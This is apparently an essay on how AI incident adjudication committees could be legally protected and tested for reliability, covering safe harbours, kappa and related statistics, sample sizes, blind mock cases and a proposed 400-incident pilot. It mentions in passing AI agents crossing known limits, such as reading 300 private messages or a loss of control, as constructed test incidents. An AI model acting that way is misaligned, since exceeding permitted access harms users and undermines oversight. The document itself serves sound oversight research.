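Hoefer points out that a candid incident report may show what failed, what engineers knew and when they knew it. Such a report helps other companies prevent the next incident, but also helps anyone suing the developer. ABC News reports that the Hugging Face break-in has already led to a lawsuit against OpenAI. A committee's published reasons could be even more useful to a claimant than the company's own report, because they come from independent experts.

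Suppose a lawsuit could cost a company $100 million, and giving candid evidence would raise its chance of losing from 10% to 25%. Candour would then add $15 million to the company's expected losses, while much of the safety benefit would go to other companies and their users. IAPS's *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* proposed a safe harbour for this reason, as GovAI later did.

A safe harbour that is too broad could let a company escape responsibility for harm by reporting it. US aviation law gives narrower protection. Nobody can use the NTSB's report on an accident as evidence in a lawsuit for damages, but courts can admit the investigators' factual reports, and victims can obtain evidence in other ways. A law on AI incidents could similarly protect the committee's classification and the company's candid explanation while leaving the logs and the company's conduct open to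 challenge. Companies that destroy evidence or knowingly mislead the committee should lose the protection.

Only a legislature can protect the committee's documents and severity labels from use in court. The committee can promise to keep a document confidential, but a court may still order it to hand the document over. The committee can also define "serious" in its charter as a description of the incident and not a finding of negligence, but a jury that saw the label might still take it as evidence of negligence.

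## Testing whether the committee is reliable

A committee needs to measure how reliable its labels are, but some methods would make almost any committee look good.

### Which figures to publish

The most useful figure is the agreement between two committees that judge the same incidents without conferring, as in the TECOS trial. A company can use it to estimate how likely a second opinion is to differ. A committee could limit the cost by sending only a random sample of its cases to a second one. It can also publish how often its own members agree on their first votes, before any discussion. MIT and Jiao and colleagues both measured agreement at that stage.

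Agreement after discussion is weak evidence that a committee is reliable, because people discuss a case in order to agree. *Adverse event detection by medical record review is reproducible* cites an experiment in which 13 doctors rated 95 hospital records, discussed them in pairs and rated them again. Agreement within pairs on whether medical care had caused the patient's problem rose from 0.46 to 0.71, on a scale similar to kappa's. But agreement between doctors from different pairs rose only from 0.36 to 0.40, so each pair had mostly settled on its own answer.

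Discussion may still improve verdicts. In *Problems with Evidence Assessment in COVID-19 Health Policy Impact Evaluation (PEACHPIE)*, three reviewers scored the strength of published studies. Their consensus matched the lowest of their separate scores in 21 of 27 cases. The paper takes this as a sign that discussion catches flaws some reviewers had missed, but it could also mean that reviewers usually give in to whoever scored lowest.

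A committee that rates severity on a scale should report separately how often its members agree that an incident crosses the threshold. *A comprehensive guide to study the agreement and reliability* (Vanbelle, Hernandez Engelhart and Blix, 2024) gives an example from childbirth in which two experts classified 33 recordings of babies' heartbeats as normal, suspicious or pathological. They chose the same category for 23 and were never more than one step apart. But one expert called 12 recordings pathological, and the other agreed on only 6 of those. If that label triggered emergency surgery, they would have disagreed about whether to operate in the other 6 cases.

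### When serious incidents are rare

Suppose two raters judge 100 incidents, of which very few are serious:

| | Rater B: serious | Rater B: not serious | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Rater A: serious | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Rater A: not serious | 2 | 95 | 97 |
| Total | 3 | 97 | 100 |

Two raters who each label 3% of incidents "serious" would agree on 94.2% of incidents by chance (0.03² + 0.97²). If they actually agree on 96%, kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is only about 0.31. The low figure reflects a real problem, because when one rater says "serious", the other agrees only one time in three.

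Kappa can still mislead here because it depends heavily on single incidents. If the raters had agreed that one of the four disputed incidents was serious, kappa would be 0.56. If they had disagreed on the one incident they both called serious, kappa would be slightly below zero.

Kappa also falls as serious incidents become rarer, even if the raters are just as accurate. If two raters each recognise 90% of serious incidents and clear 95% of the others, with independent errors, their kappa is 0.72 when half the incidents are serious and 0.41 when 5% are. A committee could therefore appear less reliable because AI systems had become safer.

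Popchanovska and colleagues published AI incident data that include a similar case. Two annotators checked 300 records for responses that involved protections against conflicts of interest. They agreed on 97% of the records, but kappa was 0.17 because only one record got the label from both annotators. A rare label does not always produce a low kappa. A language model and one of the annotators applied another rare label, environmental impact management, to the same 10 records, which gave a kappa of 1.

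Committees should therefore publish the full table of counts alongside kappa, so that readers can see how often a second rater confirmed a "serious" label (33% in the example above) and a "not serious" label (98%).

### Choosing a statistic

Gwet's AC1, the coefficient that the GLASSY trial reported, gives a much higher figure when one label dominates:

AC1 = (observed agreement − 2q(1 − q)) / (1 − 2q(1 − q))

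Here q is the average share of incidents that the two raters call serious. For the table above, q is 3% and AC1 is 0.96. *High Agreement and High Prevalence* recommends AC1 over kappa when one label applies to more than about 60% of cases.

Vach and Gerke (2023), in *Gwet's AC1 is not a substitute for Cohen's kappa*, object that 2q(1 − q) is the rate at which two unconnected raters would disagree, so it is a strange baseline for agreement. They show that AC1 can be high even when agreement is as low as it can be. Suppose two raters each call 10 of 100 incidents serious but never choose the same one. Kappa is −0.11, while AC1 is 0.76. A committee meant to identify serious incidents should not rely on a statistic that can be this high when its raters never agree on which incidents are serious. AC1 can supplement kappa, but the verbal scale on which a kappa of 0.31 is "fair" does not apply to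 it.

Weighted kappa, which gives partial credit for close ratings, suits a severity scale:

weighted kappa = 1 − (observed weighted disagreement / weighted disagreement expected by chance)

Linear weights count a gap of two steps twice as much as a gap of one, while the quadratic weights that MIT used count it four times as much. For the heartbeat recordings, the published counts give an unweighted kappa of 0.55, a linear weighted kappa of 0.66 and a quadratic weighted kappa of 0.77. The committee should choose the weights before it sees the results so that it can't pick the most flattering figure.

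Krippendorff's alpha also handles ordered categories and missing ratings, so it suits a committee that draws a different panel for each case. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (2025) used it because pairs drawn from 16 volunteers had scored different reports on AI models. *Measuring inter-rater reliability for nominal data* (Zapf, Castell and colleagues, 2016) simulated datasets with half the ratings missing at random. Alpha stayed accurate, while Fleiss' kappa, another statistic for several raters, was off by more than 20%. But if adjudicators skip the hardest cases, the missing ratings are not random, and alpha will probably be too high.

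| Statistic | When it fits | Main caution |
|---|---|---|
| Kappa | Two raters or committees decide whether an incident crosses a threshold | Depends on the share of serious incidents |
| Weighted kappa | Two raters use a severity scale | Depends on the weights |
| Krippendorff's alpha | Several raters, changing panels or missing ratings | Has the same problem with rare cases as kappa |
| Gwet's AC1 | A supplement when nearly all incidents get the same label | Can be high when raters never agree on a serious incident |

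None of these, in its standard form, handles an incident with several labels, such as a cyberattack that is also a loss of control. *Measuring agreement among several raters* proposes a version of kappa for that purpose and advises checking the result for each category.

### How many incidents a test needs

*CBCT-Based Orthodontic Classification Using Commercial AI*, a study of software that analyses dental scans, gives an approximate formula for the 95% margin of error on kappa:

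margin ≈ 1.96 × √(observed agreement × (1 − observed agreement) / (n × (1 − chance agreement)²))

Here n is the number of incidents. If two raters agree on 85% of incidents and would agree on 71% by chance, kappa is about 0.48 and the margins are:

| Incidents | Margin | Plausible range for kappa |
|---:|---:|---|
| 50 | 0.34 | 0.14 to 0.82 |
| 100 | 0.24 | 0.24 to 0.72 |
| 200 | 0.17 | 0.31 to 0.65 |
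| 590 | 0.10 | 0.38 to 0.58 |

A test with 100 incidents cannot distinguish a poor committee from a good one. The problem is much worse for rare cases. With 96% agreement and 94.2% expected by chance, the margin of error for 100 incidents is 0.66, and reducing it to 0.10 would take about 4,400 incidents.

Testing the committee on a sample with many more serious incidents than usual would reduce the number of incidents needed. If half the incidents are serious, chance agreement is about 50%, and with the same 85% raw agreement, about 200 incidents are enough to estimate kappa with a margin of 0.10. *Sample size calculation for data reliability and diagnostic performance* gives a sample size of 784 for a margin of 0.05 in a similar case. The committee would have to disclose how it chose the sample, because kappa would probably be lower on its ordinary cases.

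The formula is unreliable for small samples and for agreement close to 100%. In *Evaluation Blindness* (2026), the author and an engineer at Meta separately sorted 20 AI incidents into types of failure and agreed on all of them. The formula gives this result a margin of error of zero, but the result is compatible with a true agreement rate as low as 83%, or a kappa of about 0.79.

Zapf and colleagues recommend the bootstrap instead of the usual large-sample formula for Fleiss' kappa. A computer repeatedly draws incidents at random from the original sample, allowing repeats, and recalculates kappa each time. The middle 95% of the results is the plausible range. The bootstrap also fails when agreement is perfect, because every new sample shows perfect agreement too. Such cases need an exact calculation of the possible agreement rate.

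Testing the committee on more incidents cannot make up for having too few raters. In *Reliability of the Peer-Review Process for Adverse Event Rating*, 30 doctors reviewed 319 cases. Kappa for different pairs of doctors ranged from −0.07 to 0.62, with a median of 0.26. A test with only one pair could have made the process look worthless or fairly good, depending on the pair.

### Routine checks

A committee can test its consistency by judging some old cases again without being told which ones are repeats. The Dutch hospital committee in *Adverse event detection by medical record review is reproducible* did this with 50 records from several years earlier, so that members would be less likely to remember them. Kappa between its two verdicts was 0.64 on whether care had injured the patient and 0.32 on whether the injury was preventable. The paper suggests that the second figure was low because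 the committee had no clear definition of "preventable".

Individual experts also contradict themselves. Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues (2012), in *Repeatability and Reproducibility of Decisions by Latent Fingerprint Examiners*, retested 72 examiners after about seven months. The examiners repeated 89.1% of their decisions that two prints matched and 90.1% of their decisions that they did not. Most of the changed answers became "inconclusive". Famous AI incidents would be poor choices for a repeat test because adjudicators would remember them.

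Constructed cases test whether verdicts are correct. Since 2015, the Houston Forensic Science Center has slipped mock cases into its firearms examiners' ordinary work. A separate quality division prepares them, and managers set the expected results in advance. *Blind testing in firearms* (Neuman, Hundl and colleagues, 2022) reports no wrong matches or wrong exclusions in 51 cases. But examiners answered "inconclusive" in 40.3% of the comparisons where the true answer was a match or a non-match. The centre accepts such answers if the evidence justifies them, and it made some cases difficult on purpose.

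Engineers could create a test case for AI incidents by having an agent cross a known limit in a sealed test environment and turning the logs into a case file. The file should be blinded so that adjudicators do not suspect a real company of something it never did. The committee should count "undetermined" verdicts separately, because otherwise it could avoid errors by not reaching decisions.

Mock cases make up about 5% of the Houston examiners' output. At that rate, a committee with 200 cases a year would judge only 10 mock cases. Even if it got all 10 right, its true error rate could be as high as 26%, so it would need to combine results from several years or share cases with other committees.

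Judging old cases again can reveal drift, a gradual change in the committee's standards. The Dutch committee judged twice whether 23 injuries were preventable. It called 17 preventable the first time and 11 the second. Seven verdicts changed from preventable to not preventable, and one changed the other way. A split at least this uneven would occur by chance about 7% of the time, so this is only weak evidence of drift. An AI incident committee could judge a fixed set of files every six months and investigate if most of the changed verdicts went the same way.

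The committee should also publish its results by developer, including how often it raised or lowered the developer's own label. Averages can be useful even when single judgments are unreliable. *Changes in weekend and weekday care quality of emergency medical admissions* found low agreement between reviewers on individual patients' care, but its averages of 50 records per hospital were much more reliable. However, averaging does not remove a bias that all the adjudicators share, such as distrust of one company.

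Individual adjudicators need monitoring too. How often the tie-breaker sides against each adjudicator is a more useful measure than how many cases go to a tie-breaker. Perceptive (2024), a company that monitors the readers of medical images in trials, says that sending more than 30% of cases to a tie-breaker usually indicates poor readers. But even two readers who are each right 80% of the time would disagree more often than that, and contested incidents are hard by definition.

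### When a committee agrees and is wrong

Suppose 20 of 100 incidents are serious, but developers have left the decisive logs out of the files for 10 of them. Two committees might both identify the other 10 and call everything else minor. Their kappa would be 1, although they had missed half the serious incidents. Adjudicators can also agree and be wrong because they share a mistaken assumption or follow a charter that leaves out an important kind of harm.

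A committee can check its verdicts against several substitutes for the truth:

| Substitute for the truth | What it can test | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Constructed incidents | Judgments about what an agent did | Real incidents may be messier |
| A later, fuller investigation | Verdicts based on an early case file | Investigators can be wrong too |
| Rerunning the system | Claims about technical causes | Needs the original model and settings |
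| A second file assembled by another team | Whether staff left out important evidence | Both teams may lack the same logs |
| Later harm from the same fault | Severity ratings | Companies may fix the worst faults first |

The last substitute resembles PURSUIT's use of later deaths, but it could give the opposite result. If a "serious" label leads a company to repair a fault quickly, that fault may cause less harm afterwards than one the committee called minor.

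None of these tests can show that a threshold is in the right place. If engineers build an incident in which an agent reads 300 private messages, they know exactly what the agent did, but whether that is "serious" still depends on the charter.

### A pilot with 400 incidents

Nobody has tested whether blinding or a detailed charter improves the classification of contested AI incidents. A pilot could test both by assigning 400 of them at random to four groups:

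| | Detailed charter | Bare legal text |
|---|---:|---:|
| Blinded case file | 100 | 100 |
| Open case file | 100 | 100 |

The pilot would need 24 adjudicators, randomly divided into eight committees of three. Four committees would use the charter, and four would have only the wording of a law, such as the EU AI Act's definition of a serious incident. The two groups have to be different people because adjudicators can't forget the charter after studying it. Two committees that never confer would judge each incident, so each committee would judge 100. The organisers would use existing database labels to choose incidents so that about half were likely to be serious.

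The primary outcome would be the two committees' agreement, measured by kappa, on whether an incident was serious, compared between the charter and the bare text. Each committee's verdict would be the majority of its first votes. Members would also estimate the probability that the incident was serious, because *Adjudication and Statistical Efficiency* ranks averaged probabilities as more informative than forced votes.

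With 200 incidents under each set of rules, a kappa of 0.60 would have a margin of error of about 0.11. The pilot would have roughly an 80% chance of detecting a true difference in kappa of 0.23 between the charter and the bare text, but could easily miss a smaller one.

The effect of blinding needs a measure other than agreement, because two committees that both distrust a company might agree more often when they can see its name. The organisers should compare the share of each developer's incidents that committees label serious in blinded and open files. Random assignment should make the two shares similar unless the developer's name affects the committees' judgements. If one developer accounted for 100 of the incidents, the margin of error on the difference would be about 20 percentage points, so the pilot could detect only a large bias.

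The organisers should publish their pass marks before the pilot begins. The marks below are a judgment, based partly on the kappa of about 0.60 between the two medical committees in TECOS.

| Result | What it would mean |
|---|---|
| Kappa of at least 0.60 with the charter and clearly lower with the bare text | Supports adjudication under a charter |
| Kappa of at least 0.60 with both | Supports adjudication, but not the cost of a detailed charter |
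| Kappa of 0.40 to 0.59 with the charter | Revise the charter and test it on new incidents |
| Kappa below 0.40 with the charter | Counts against using the labels for individual legal duties |
| Fewer than 90% of constructed cases right, whatever the kappa | Counts against adjudication, because the committees may share errors |
| Majority verdicts agree no better than single members of different committees | Counts against paying for three readers |

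There are no published reading times for AI incidents, so the estimate of reader hours assumes 45 minutes per file:

| Task | Hours per adjudicator | Hours for all 24 |
|---|---:|---:|
| 100 incidents | 75 | 1,800 |
| 10 hidden duplicates | 7.5 | 180 |
| 10 constructed cases | 7.5 | 180 |
| Discussion of split votes | 10 | 240 |
| Training | 5 | 120 |
| Total | 105 | 2,520 |

The total would be 1,800 hours at half an hour per file and 6,120 hours at two hours per file. Staff would need another 1,600 hours to prepare the 400 files, at four hours each. Four hours is far less time than METR spent on the Hugging Face break-in, so most files would have to rely on evidence that was already available.
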